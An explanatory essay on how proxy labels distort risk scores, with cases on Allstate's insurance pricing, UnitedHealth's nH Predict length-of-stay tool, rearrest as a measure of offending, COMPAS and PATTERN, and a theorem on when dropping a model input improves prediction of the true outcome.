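A gradual transition to the prices indicated by the risk model does not explain why some customers would have moved towards them faster than others. In its news story on the findings, The Markup (2020) compared two 42-year-old women in the same county. The model indicated a rise of about $1,166 for each, but the woman paying $3,611 would have paid $706 more and the woman paying $1,885 would have paid $86 more.

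The Markup called the result a "suckers list" of big spenders. The label fits some of the overcharged customers, such as a 36-year-old man who was paying more than $7,500 when his price under Allstate's risk model was $3,750. Allstate proposed to lower his price by $26. The label fits poorly for the customers facing large increases, because they were paying too little according to the same model.

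Allstate said the adjustment was meant to avoid sudden price changes that might drive customers away, which is a reason to limit increases but not to withhold reductions. When defending a later plan in Georgia, it said its rate changes were revenue neutral. Keeping revenue neutral would be a reason to delay both increases and reductions, because an insurer loses income if it phases in increases slowly but cuts prices at once. Even so, customers whom Allstate considered overcharged would have kept subsidising those it considered undercharged.

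Maryland's regulator rejected the plan in May 2014, finding that it did not treat customers with similar risks equally. Allstate told The Markup that its rating plans comply with state laws, and called the reporting "inaccurate and misleading" because the Maryland plan never took effect. The company did not challenge any specific part of the statistical analysis. The Markup found retention models in Allstate's current pricing plans in at least ten other states, but could not tell whether they worked the same way.

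A California lawsuit over Allstate's alleged price optimisation ended in a $25 million settlement covering more than 1.2 million policyholders. Tycko & Zavareei's *Federal Court Approves $25 Million Class Action Settlement* (2024), a notice from the plaintiffs' lawyers, reports that Allstate admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to stop using price optimisation for car insurance in the state.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that most home and motor insurers identified customers who were unlikely to switch and took this into account when setting prices. Since January 2022, the FCA has required insurers to offer renewing customers a price no higher than an equivalent new customer would pay, and it has measured the effects of this rule.

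Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) evaluate the rule for the FCA in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*. Before the rule, new motor customers paid an average of only £20.76 more than existing ones. Afterwards they paid £109.19 more. The earlier difference was too small because renewing customers were a much lower risk, so they were being overcharged. The FCA estimates that its package of reforms lowered motor premiums by an average of £6.63 per policy, and it found no statistically significant effect on home premiums. The reforms seem to have changed how premiums are split between new and existing customers more than they reduced the average price.

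### Predicted length of stay

The tool nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing facility. Its developer, naviHealth, was a subsidiary of Optum, which sells Impact Pro. The insurer UnitedHealthcare used nH Predict for members of its Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run alternatives to standard Medicare.

A coverage decision is meant to depend on how much care the patient needs. Records show only how long earlier patients stayed, and a stay can end because the patient recovered, because relatives took over the care or because the insurer stopped paying. A model trained on stays that insurers had cut short would partly predict insurers' past decisions.

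A prediction of need that is accurate on average can still be a bad limit on coverage. Suppose ten similar patients need 10, 12, 14, 15, 16, 18, 20, 24, 30 and 41 days of care. The average is 20, so a model that predicts 20 days for each of them is right on average. If the insurer stops paying on day 20, three patients lose a total of 35 days of care they needed. The harm comes from treating an average as a maximum, and checking the model's average error would not reveal it.

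### The UnitedHealth lawsuit

Patients and the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarises their allegation that UnitedHealth and naviHealth used nH Predict to deny care in breach of the patients' insurance agreements. They also allege that the tool overrode physicians' decisions, according to Becker's Payer Issues in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealth calls the allegations unfounded and says that medical directors make the decisions, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

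The court's rulings so far concern which claims can proceed and what evidence UnitedHealth must produce. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them (DLA Piper, *Lawsuit over AI usage by Medicare Advantage plans allowed to proceed*, 2025). He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith continue, and excused the plaintiffs from first completing Medicare's appeals process.

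The Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) quotes Tunheim as explaining that the court would only have to investigate whether the insurer "complied with its own written documents". The surviving claims therefore depend largely on who or what made the decisions, and much less on how accurate nH Predict is, so either side could win whether its predictions were good or poor.

In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal documents, granting the plaintiffs' requests at least partly in six of seven categories. HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) notes that the order, which does not decide the merits, lets the plaintiffs seek evidence on how the algorithm works and whether UnitedHealth meant it to replace physicians' judgement.

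UnitedHealth later asked to add a defence that the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) describes as more than a year late. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota granted the request on 1 September 2026, and its *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence. At that point the court had made no finding about the tool's accuracy or about whether UnitedHealth had broken its contracts.

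### Why successful appeals do not give an error rate

The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth knows its model "has a 90% error rate", quoted in Mealey's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026). No court has found this to be true. The figure would be misleading if it came from the share of appeals that succeed, because patients who appeal may differ greatly from those who don't.

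Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, 20 patients appeal and 18 of them win. The success rate is 90%. Assume that the appeals process always reaches the right answer. The same record could come from two very different insurers:

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 900 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Patients who appeal a wrongful denial | 18 of 900 (2%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |
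| Patients who appeal a correct denial | 2 of 100 (2%) | 2 of 900 (0.2%) |
| Appeals that succeed | 18 of 20 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Share of denials that are wrong | 90% | 10% |

At insurer A, patients are equally likely to appeal whether the denial is right or wrong, so the success rate of appeals matches the error rate of denials. At insurer B, patients who were wrongly denied are much more likely to appeal, and the success rate is nine times the error rate.

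More generally, if a is the share of denials that patients appeal and v is the share of those appeals that succeed, the share of all denials that are wrong lies between

a × v and a × v + (1 − a)

The lower limit holds if every unappealed denial was correct, and the upper limit holds if every one was wrong. With a = 0.02 and v = 0.9, the range runs from 1.8% to 99.8%. The few appeals provide almost no information about the other 980 patients. This problem is closely related to selective labels, where outcomes are visible only for people who received one of the possible decisions.

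The share of denials that are wrong is not the prediction tool's error rate, because it leaves out patients whose care the insurer approved and includes mistakes by staff who departed from the prediction. A successful appeal may also rest on medical evidence that nobody had at the time of the denial.

Independent clinicians could better estimate the share of denials that were wrongful by reviewing a random sample of all denials, whether or not the patient appealed. If they found 40 wrongful denials in a sample of 400, the estimate would be 10%, plus or minus about three percentage points. To judge the tool, they would also need to compare its predicted lengths of stay with the care each patient turned out to need, including patients whose care the insurer had approved.

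## Rearrest used as a measure of offending

Most recidivism tools predict rearrest because an offence that nobody reports leaves no file for courts to review. How well rearrest measures offending therefore depends on whom the police catch. Errors in refusing health insurance claims are easier to check, since clinicians can review a sample of refused claims and judge which patients needed care.

### How offending becomes rearrest

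Let Y be 1 if a released person commits a new offence during the follow-up period, and let Y′ be 1 if the police arrest that person. Then

P(Y′ = 1) = P(Y = 1) × P(Y′ = 1 | Y = 1) + P(Y = 0) × P(Y′ = 1 | Y = 0)

A person's chance of rearrest is the chance that they offend times the chance that an offender gets arrested, plus the chance that they are arrested without having committed an offence.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 released prisoners each include 200 people who reoffend. Police arrest 50% of the offenders in the first group, 25% of those in the second, and nobody else, so the rearrest rates are 10% and 5%. A model that is perfectly calibrated for rearrest, and can tell the groups apart by neighbourhood or past arrests, will give them average risks of 10% and 5%. It will rate the first group as twice as risky, although both groups reoffended at the same rate. If police also arrest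 1% of the 800 non-offenders in each group, the rearrest rates become 10.8% and 5.8%. Collecting more arrest records would make these figures more precise but would not remove the gap between the groups.

The distortion is smaller for people who offend often. If each offence carries the same independent chance of arrest, a, then someone who commits n offences has a chance of at least one arrest of

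1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If the chance that an offence leads to arrest is 50% in one group and 25% in the other, the chances of at least one rearrest are 50% and 25% after one offence, and 97% and 76% after five. A yes-or-no rearrest label therefore differs most between the groups when people offend once or twice, which is also when a mistaken high score is hardest to defend.

### Drug arrests in Seattle

Drug possession seldom has a victim who calls the police, so arrests depend heavily on where officers look. Beckett, Nyrop and colleagues (2005), in *Drug Use, Drug Possession Arrests, and the Question of Race*, compared drug users with people arrested for possession in Seattle, where 8.4% of residents were Black. The arrest data came from police incident reports from January 1999 to April 2001. The data on users came from a 2002 survey at the city's needle exchanges and from admissions to publicly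 funded treatment in 2000, excluding patients sent by a court. The treatment data probably undercount white users, who can more often pay for private care, so they are the more cautious comparison.

| Drug | Black share of treatment admissions | Black share of possession arrests | Possession arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crack cocaine | 47% or 55% | 63% | 3,058 |
| Methamphetamine | 5% | 10% | 239 |
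| Powder cocaine | 27% | 23% | 133 |
| Heroin | 22% | 13% | 638 |

(The study gives the crack share in treatment as 47.4%, but the counts printed beside its significance test work out at 55%.)

Black people were over-represented among crack arrests by either measure. For powder cocaine, the difference could easily be due to chance. For heroin, Black people made up a smaller share of arrests than of treatment admissions, though the needle-exchange survey showed no significant difference.

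Most of the overall disparity came from the police focus on crack. The treatment data contain about as many crack users (1,532) as heroin users (1,511), yet police made nearly five times as many arrests for crack. Undercover officers asked for crack in more than two-thirds of the operations where they tried to buy drugs, and some turned down heroin or powder cocaine when a dealer offered it. A risk tool trained to predict rearrest for possession would have rated a Seattle crack user as far riskier than a heroin user who used drugs just as often.

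Arrests for selling drugs followed a similar pattern. Beckett, Nyrop and Pfingst (2006) found in *Race, Drugs, and Policing* that 64% of people arrested for delivery were Black. They attributed the disparity to the focus on crack, the priority given to outdoor markets and the concentration of police in racially mixed areas. In *Race and Drug Law Enforcement in Seattle*, Beckett (2008) found a share of 67% in a four-month sample from 2005–2006 and estimated that Black people selling drugs downtown were 13.6 times as likely to be arrested as white people doing the same there. That ratio calls for more caution than the arrest shares, because the racial mix of drug sellers has to be estimated from surveys and street observation, and because civil liberties lawyers and public defenders commissioned the work for a lawsuit over Seattle's drug enforcement.

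### Violent crime in 16 states

Violence usually has a victim who can describe the offender, and police have less freedom to ignore it. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues calculated the share of violent offences that led to an arrest. They used about 3.5 million offences that police in 16 US states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each offence involved one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or white.

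| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

The gap is in the opposite direction from the one in crack arrests in Seattle. It is large for robbery and assault and small for murder and rape. Based on these figures, rearrest for robbery would understate offending by Black people more than by white people.

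Much of this gap is due to geography. In Memphis, Tennessee, 26% of recorded simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, the arrest rate was 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders, which produced a 20-point gap in arrest rates across the state.

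Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into cases with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Record-keeping could also produce some of the differences, for instance if some forces do not report offences that end without an arrest.

The researchers then adjusted for circumstances such as the weapon, the location and whether the victim knew the offender. White offenders still had about 27% higher odds of arrest for robbery, but only 3% to 4% higher odds for assault, and there was no significant difference for murder or rape. These estimates were also unstable. When the victim was Black, the link between the offender being white and being arrested weakened or reversed. Fogliato and colleagues therefore warn against drawing any causal conclusion about race from the model, and the same warning applies to earlier studies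 that used similar regressions.

### The case for violent arrests as a label

Many researchers who test recidivism tools prefer rearrest for violence to rearrest for any crime. Their best evidence comes from victim surveys, which include crimes whether or not anyone called the police. The racial mix of violent offenders described by victims roughly matches the mix among people arrested. The FBI data also show low arrest rates for Black offenders, which is evidence against the idea that police arrest them too readily for violence.

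This is a good reason to prefer violent arrests to drug arrests when the worry is that a label overstates Black people's offending, but it does not make violent arrests an accurate measure of violence. Suppose a person in Memphis and a person in Nashville each have a 20% chance of committing one simple assault that police record. Their chances of arrest for it are about 5% and 11%, respectively. A model trained on both cities would tend to underestimate the risk of people like the one in Memphis. Even if neighbourhood were removed from the model's inputs, the label would still omit offences that did not lead to an arrest.

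The chance of arrest also varies by offence. Averaged over the states, 29% of recorded rapes led to an arrest, compared with 63% of aggravated assaults. If two men are equally likely to commit a violent crime, but one is prone to rape and the other to aggravated assault, the first is less than half as likely to be arrested. Fogliato and colleagues point out that a judge relying on a score that predicts rearrest could be too lenient with sex offenders.

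All these rates cover only crimes that reached the police. According to the national victim survey, only about two in five violent victimisations reached them in 2019. If 60% of recorded assaults lead to an arrest but police hear of only 40% of all assaults, the arrest rate per assault is 24%.

A label that counts rearrest for any crime combines these errors. It may overstate some groups' drug offending relative to others and understate their violent offending. These errors could partly cancel in a group average while individual scores stayed wrong.

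### How far arrest records distort the scores

A risk score can be less biased than the rearrest data it is trained on, because the tool may use few of the inputs that indicate who is likely to be caught. In *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) reviewed the research on race, arrest and offending. They found that most tests of recidivism tools in effect treat arrest as an unbiased measure of crime, and that little research has tried to measure how much of the bias in arrest records carries over to the scores.

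In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) sampled 10,000 people from the arrest records of Harris County, Texas, and calculated the scores that four risk tools in current use would give them. Black people scored higher than white people of the same sex with similar ages and arrest records, by 0.5% to 2.8% of each tool's range.

The researchers then estimated the crimes missing from the records. For each type of offence and each demographic group, they used

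crimes = arrests ÷ arrest rate

taking the arrest rates from national surveys of drug users and crime victims. If police make an arrest for one in ten of one group's drug offences and one in twenty of another's, three arrests stand for 30 offences in the first group and 60 in the second. Zilka and colleagues assigned some of the unrecorded offences to people in the sample and the rest to people with no arrest record. When they matched people on this partly simulated history instead of on arrests alone, the gap between Black and white scores grew to between 4.5 and 11.0 points.

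The increase is substantial, though ten points is only half a point on a tool scored from 1 to 6. Its direction is more certain than its size. The simulation will tend to make a group look overscored if it assumes that group has fewer hidden offences per arrest, so the result depends on the accuracy of the survey estimates behind that assumption. The study is also mainly evidence about the tools' inputs. All four tools count past arrests or convictions, and those records would distort the scores even if the developers had trained the tools on a perfect record of later crimes.

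### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a commercial tool then sold by Northpointe, scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared its scores with later criminal records in Broward County, Florida. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) reports that, among defendants counted as not having reoffended, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a high-risk rating.

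Northpointe replied that this was the wrong test of bias. It argued that a given COMPAS rating meant about the same chance of recidivism for Black and white defendants. Later work showed that an imperfect tool cannot meet both standards when the groups' recorded recidivism rates differ.

An invented example with two groups of 1,000 people shows why, and what both tests leave out. The last two rows assume that 600 people in each group really reoffended, and that the tool marked undetected offenders as high risk at the same rate as everyone else in their group who was not arrested.

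| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| People marked high risk | 500 | 300 |
| New arrest, among those marked high risk | 300 of 500 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| Marked high risk, among those with no new arrest | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |
| Reoffended, among those marked high risk | 340 of 500 (68%) | 231 of 300 (77%) |
| Marked high risk, among those who did not reoffend | 160 of 400 (40%) | 69 of 400 (17%) |

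People marked high-risk are rearrested at the same rate in both groups, which is the kind of equality Northpointe defended. The false alarm rates, also measured by arrests, differ between the groups, which is what ProPublica objected to. Northpointe's side could attribute that difference to different rates of recidivism. But under the assumption in the last two rows, the groups reoffend at the same rate overall, so that explanation fails, and the share of people marked high-risk who reoffend now differs between the groups. A different assumption about hidden offences could produce the opposite result.

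ProPublica and Northpointe both used criminal records to decide who had reoffended, so neither tested whether COMPAS predicted offending. The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) cautions against calling a tool unbiased because it predicts rearrest equally well across races. The dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe has lasted partly because each side calculated correctly for the outcome it used.

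Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reanalyze the Broward data with three methods meant to isolate the effect of race. The first reweights the sample so that Black people and everyone else have similar recorded characteristics, the second matches similar individuals, and the third is a causal forest, a machine-learning method. Depending on the method, Black people received risk scores 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai attribute this bias mainly to data that reflect existing discrimination, including disparities in rearrest, and find that regression models then amplify it.

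Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also conclude that making the scores fairer need not make them worse at predicting crime. If the arrest label is biased, a model that becomes less accurate at predicting arrests may become more accurate at predicting offending. This is logically correct, but criminal records cannot show that it happened. They say that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes, as opposed to who gets arrested. Their further claim, that no evidence shows Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, is hard to reconcile with the victim surveys, at least for violent crime.

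In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson calls adjustments that equalise predictions across races superficial at best and counterproductive at worst. The objection is strongest when nobody can estimate how arrests differ from offending, since an adjustment might then move the scores further from the true risk of offending. It is weaker for drug crimes, where self-reports and treatment records provide at least a rough check.

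### Missed court dates and flight

Before trial, judges also want to know whether a defendant will come back to court. Coston and colleagues describe the predicted outcome as failure to appear. Someone who leaves the country fails to appear, and so does someone who confuses the date, cannot get time off work or is in hospital. If the judge's concern is flight, a missed date is a proxy label, and

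P(missed date) = P(flight) + P(missed date without flight)

Suppose one defendant has no car and works irregular shifts. He has a 30% chance of missing a hearing and a 0.5% chance of fleeing. Another has money and relatives abroad, with a 6% chance of missing a hearing and a 5% chance of fleeing. A score trained on missed hearings would rate the first defendant as five times as risky, even though the second is ten times as likely to flee. A reminder or a lift to court might help the first defendant attend, but it would not stop the second from fleeing.

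A court may care about every missed hearing, because each one wastes the time of witnesses and staff. A missed hearing is then the outcome the court wants to predict, so it is a sound label. Liu and colleagues take roughly this view when they write that detention should be for those at greatest risk of failing to appear or committing another crime. Problems arise when a tool predicts ordinary absences and a judge reads its score as the chance that someone will abscond. A failure-to-appear rate can't be used to tell how often that reading is wrong, because it counts ordinary absences and absconding together.

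### PATTERN and federal prisoners

PATTERN, the federal prison tool, counts both rearrests and returns to custody as recidivism. People can be returned to custody for breaking the terms of their release, without committing a new crime. The measure also misses unsolved crimes, such as a burglary for which no one is arrested.

The Justice Department's latest review, published by the National Institute of Justice, followed people released between October 2018 and September 2019. Within three years, 44.8% had a recorded general recidivism event and 17.2% had an arrest for violence. The tool sorted people well on both outcomes:

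| Risk level at last assessment | General recidivism, men | General recidivism, women | Violent recidivism, men | Violent recidivism, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 9.6% | 7.4% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Low | 31.4% | 33.7% | 10.3% | 7.3% |
| Medium | 58.9% | 55.8% | 21.1% | 17.1% |
| High | 77.5% | 69.7% | 38.7% | 21.4% |

*Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025) also found PATTERN highly predictive. Labrecque and Hester are the consultants the institute hired for its own reviews, so the study is only partly independent.

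The same figures are less impressive as predictions about individuals. Of the men rated medium or high risk for violence, 32% had a violent arrest within three years. The other 68% include men who committed no violence and men who were violent but never arrested for it, in unknown proportions. The violence tool missed 76% of the women who were later arrested for violence, although there were only 285 such women. This is a practical drawback of using violent arrest as the label, since it is rarer than arrest for any offense and gives developers fewer cases to learn from.

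The institute modelled recidivism using both the PATTERN score and race, and found that the tool overpredicted recidivism for Black, Hispanic and Asian people. On the general scale, men and women in these groups had less recidivism than white men and women with the same score. Such overprediction can happen whether a group's overall rate is high or low. Black men had a higher rate than men as a whole (50.0% against 46.8%), while Black women had a lower rate than white women (26.6% against 34.2%).

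That test compares PATTERN's scores with rearrests, so it measures the calibration error but not the gap between rearrest and offending. If police catch Black offenders more readily than white offenders, as the Seattle figures suggest for crack, then PATTERN overstates Black people's relative risk of offending by more than the test shows. If police catch them less readily, as in the FBI data on robbery, then the overstatement is smaller than the test shows, and PATTERN could even understate that risk. The federal figures do not show which effect is larger.

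The Justice Department has reduced the tool's racial impact by moving the cutoffs between risk levels. That changes who qualifies for extra credit towards early release, but not what the score predicts. The institute thinks a reconviction label might remove some of the racial differences in prediction, though in August 2024 it did not know when the data would be ready. Using reconviction would exclude some arrests of innocent people, but the label would then also depend on the decisions of prosecutors and courts, and it would still miss every offence that led to no arrest. If courts convicted 60% of those arrested in each of the two groups of 1,000, the 100 arrests in the first group would lead to 60 convictions and the 50 in the second to 30, so the first group would still look twice as risky.

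## Why a better prediction of the proxy can be a worse prediction of the outcome

Developers who want a more accurate risk score usually give the model more inputs. *How Bias Hides in 'Kitchen Sink' Approaches to Data* (2024), an article from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), quotes the legal scholar Julian Nyarko's summary of this reasoning: "Let's just give the model access to as much data as possible." The advice is sound if the proxy label differs from the target outcome only by random error. It can fail if the error depends on one of the inputs. For example, adding data on where police patrol most heavily may make a model's scores better predictions of rearrest but worse predictions of offending.

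### Random error in the label

Suppose that a record equals the true value plus noise, Y′ = Y + S, and that the noise is independent of the true value. Let Y and S each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone with a recorded value of 2.83, two standard deviations above average, then has an expected true value of only 1.41. For variables with mean zero, the rule is

E[Y | Y′] = Y′ × Var(Y) ÷ (Var(Y) + Var(S))

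*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI systems trained on an imperfect measure of quality, gives a version of this formula and notes that, under it, the true value must keep rising with the proxy. An institution that selects everyone with a recorded value above 2.83 will overestimate them, since their recorded values average 3.36 and their true values average 1.68. But it still selects the right people, because a higher recorded value always means a higher expected Y.

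Anyone who checks the record only among the people selected may wrongly conclude that it is nearly useless. Its correlation with Y is 0.71 in the whole population but 0.32 among people with records above 2.83, whose records vary much less. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves that this correlation falls towards zero at the extreme while Y keeps rising. The result also covers normally distributed errors that are correlated with Y, as long as they vary less than Y does.

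Rare, very large errors are more dangerous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), a mathematical study of how measures fail when people optimise them, finds that the harm depends on how common extreme errors are. Suppose a billing system records need correctly for 99 patients in 100 and adds 10 points to the score of the other one, chosen at random. Nearly every patient recorded above 5 then has only average need and a wrong score, while those recorded between 2 and 3 really are sick.

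The ranking can also be wrong if records are noisier for one group than for another, a situation that *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) models. If the noise has a variance of 1 in one group and 3 in the other, someone with a record of 2.83 has an expected Y of 1.41 in the first group and 0.71 in the second. Someone in the first group with a record of 2 has an expected Y of 1, so they should rank above someone in the second group with a record of 2.83.

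These problems arise when an institution ranks people by their own records. A risk score instead estimates the average record among people with the same inputs, and random errors cancel out in a large average. If S is independent of the inputs X and Z, then

E[Y′ | X, Z] = E[Y | X, Z] + E[S]

so a model trained on Y′ learns to predict Y, apart from a constant. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, use this to prove that an extra input cannot increase the expected error on Y when the noise is independent. This assumes enough data to estimate the model well.

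### The theorem

Their main result covers labels with any kind of error. Let X be the inputs the developer will keep and Z the input, or group of inputs, that the developer might drop. The full model predicts F = E[Y′ | X, Z], and the reduced model predicts R = E[Y′ | X]. Then

E[(F − Y)²] − E[(R − Y)²] = E[(F − R)²] − 2 E[Cov(F, Y | X)]

The left side is the full model's mean squared error on the true outcome minus the reduced model's. The first term on the right is never negative. If the full model's prediction is uncorrelated or negatively correlated with Y among people with the same X, the right side is at least zero, so dropping Z cannot make the prediction of Y worse. If the two models ever disagree, dropping Z improves the prediction.

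The proof takes a few lines. Let D = F − R be the change in a person's prediction when the model gains Z. Then

(F − Y)² = (R − Y)² + D² + 2DR − 2DY

Among people with the same X, R is the average of F, so D averages zero. R is also the same for all of them, so 2DR averages zero too, and DY averages Cov(F, Y | X). Averaging over everyone gives the theorem.

Adding Z gives different predictions to people who received the same prediction from the reduced model. These differences add D² to the error, which is offset only if they follow real differences in Y closely enough.

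Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a simpler test for a single input, Z. Suppose the full model is linear in Z, so that F = f(X) + cZ. The weight c has the same sign as the correlation between Z and the proxy Y′, given X. If Z's correlation with the outcome Y, given X, has the opposite sign, Z moves F in the wrong direction and the developer should drop it. The developer should also drop Z if it has no correlation with Y, given X.

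This corollary gives a sufficient condition, but the theorem implies that an input can do harm in other cases too. When Y and Y′ are on the same scale and the full model is linear in Z, adding Z increases the error if, given X, its covariance with Y′ has the same sign as its covariance with Y and is more than twice as large in magnitude. Such an input carries information about Y, but the model gives it too much weight.

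### A worked model of arrests

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a simple model of policing. Z is the level of police enforcement in a person's neighbourhood, B₀ and B₁ are past and future criminal behaviour, and A₀ and A₁ are past and future arrests. All five have mean 0 and variance 1, and

B₀ = βZ + U₀  and  B₁ = βZ + U₁

A₀ = αZ + γB₀ + noise  and  A₁ = αZ + γB₁ + noise

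Here β is the effect of neighbourhood on behaviour, α is its direct effect on arrest, and γ is the effect of behaviour on arrest. U₀ and U₁ are the parts of behaviour that do not depend on neighbourhood, and their covariance, δ, represents how far behaviour persists over time. Set α, γ and δ to 0.4 and β to zero, so that neighbourhood affects arrests but not behaviour. The formulas in the supplement by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then give

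Cov(B₁, Z | A₀) = −αγδ = −0.064

Cov(A₁, Z | A₀) = α(1 − α² − γ²δ) = 0.310

Among people with the same past arrests, those from heavily policed areas will be arrested more and offend less. Neighbourhood therefore predicts arrests and offending in opposite directions, so a developer who wants to predict behaviour should leave it out. The table compares the two models using the same formulas.

| | Past arrests only | Past arrests and neighbourhood |
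|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error on future arrests | 0.950 | 0.835 |
| Mean squared error on future behaviour | 0.978 | 1.140 |
| Correlation with future arrests | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Correlation with future behaviour | 0.16 | 0.03 |

Adding neighbourhood reduces the error on arrests by 12% but raises the error on behaviour by 17%. The full model predicts behaviour worse than giving everyone the average score, which would have an error of 1. It also loses nearly all its ability to rank people by behaviour, so recalibrating the score would not fix the problem.

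The sign is negative because a person needs fewer offences to build up a given record where police are more active. Suppose two people each have three arrests in the past five years. One lives where half of all offences lead to an arrest, so three arrests suggest about six offences. The other lives where one in five do, so three arrests suggest about 15.

Suppose also that people in both areas average ten offences in five years, and that each person's offending tends to move halfway back to that average. The first person will commit about eight offences in the next five years and the second about 12.5. If arrest rates stay the same, the first will be arrested about four times and the second about 2.5 times. A model that used only their past arrests would rate them equally. A model that also used data on policing would correctly rate the first person as more likely to be arrested again, although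 the second will commit more crimes.

Leaving neighbourhood out of the model can be justified even if neighbourhood has some effect on behaviour. With the other effects still at 0.4, the corollary supports dropping it only while that effect, β, is below about 0.09. But by the full theorem, the reduced model has the smaller squared error until β reaches about 0.38, nearly as large as neighbourhood's direct effect on arrest. It also ranks people better by behaviour until β reaches about 0.28.

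### Felony arrests and hospital patients

The first of the study's two case studies uses records of 25,918 people, all Black or non-Hispanic white, arrested for felonies in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict rearrest. The reduced model used age and number of past arrests, and the full model also used whether the arrest took place in a police district with a disproportionately high number of arrests.

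The rearrests were real, but nobody had recorded the offending, so the researchers simulated it. They gave each person a chance of reoffending with log-odds of

−1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρZ

where Z is 1 for a heavily policed district and 0 elsewhere. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, the chance is 43% outside those districts. Inside them, it is 21% if ρ is −1 and 67% if ρ is 1.

The reduced model had the higher AUC for simulated offending when ρ was negative, and the full model had the higher AUC when ρ was sufficiently positive. This follows fairly directly from the set-up, because the researchers chose the value of ρ, which is the relationship between neighbourhood and offending that the corollary is about. The exercise shows how a decision about inputs depends on an assumption about crime, but it provides no evidence about which assumption is right for that county.

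The second case study, which has a measured outcome, uses a public, synthetic copy of the hospital data in which Black patients cost less than equally sick White patients. Both models predicted medical cost in the following year. The full model used 150 predictors, and the reduced model used 128, leaving out past costs, age, sex and race. The researchers then checked which of the patients ranked highest by each model had at least three chronic conditions in that year.

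The reduced model found more of these high-need patients at every programme size, and it selected more Black patients. Milliman attributes the small racial gaps in its own cost models to their not using past costs, and this result makes that explanation somewhat more plausible. But the reduced model left out 22 predictors at once, so the case study does not show how much of the gain came from dropping past costs.

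A health system that counts chronic conditions for all its patients could instead train a model on that count, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. The theorem is more useful to a developer who can measure the true outcome for only a small sample. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest using such a sample to choose the inputs, even if it is too small to train a model on.

### Why arrest data cannot settle the choice

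The sign of Z's correlation with Y′ is easy to calculate from the records, but its correlation with Y is usually unknown, and collecting more of the same records does not help. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) shows that in this arrest model, the data can only be used to estimate the total effect of neighbourhood on arrests, α + βγ, and not to separate heavier policing from more crime.

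For example, if γ and δ stay at 0.4 but α changes to 0.24 and β to 0.4, the total effect is still 0.4 and the arrest data are the same as before. But the covariance between neighbourhood and future behaviour, given past arrests, is now +0.272 instead of −0.064. Adding neighbourhood now reduces the error in predicting behaviour from 0.907 to 0.820, whereas before it raised the error from 0.978 to 1.140. A developer could not distinguish these two cases from arrest data, even with perfect records for millions of people.

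Outside evidence, such as surveys of victims or drug users, could help. But arrest patterns differ between crack offenses and robbery, so the right choice for a tool that predicts drug arrests may be wrong for one that predicts violent arrests.

Dropping an input can also discard useful information. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examines ten-year risk of colorectal cancer in 77,836 Black and White adults. A reported family history of the disease raised the odds of cancer by 74% for White participants but made no detectable difference for Black participants, probably in part because their family histories were less complete. A model without race gave family history the same weight for everyone and underestimated Black participants' risk.

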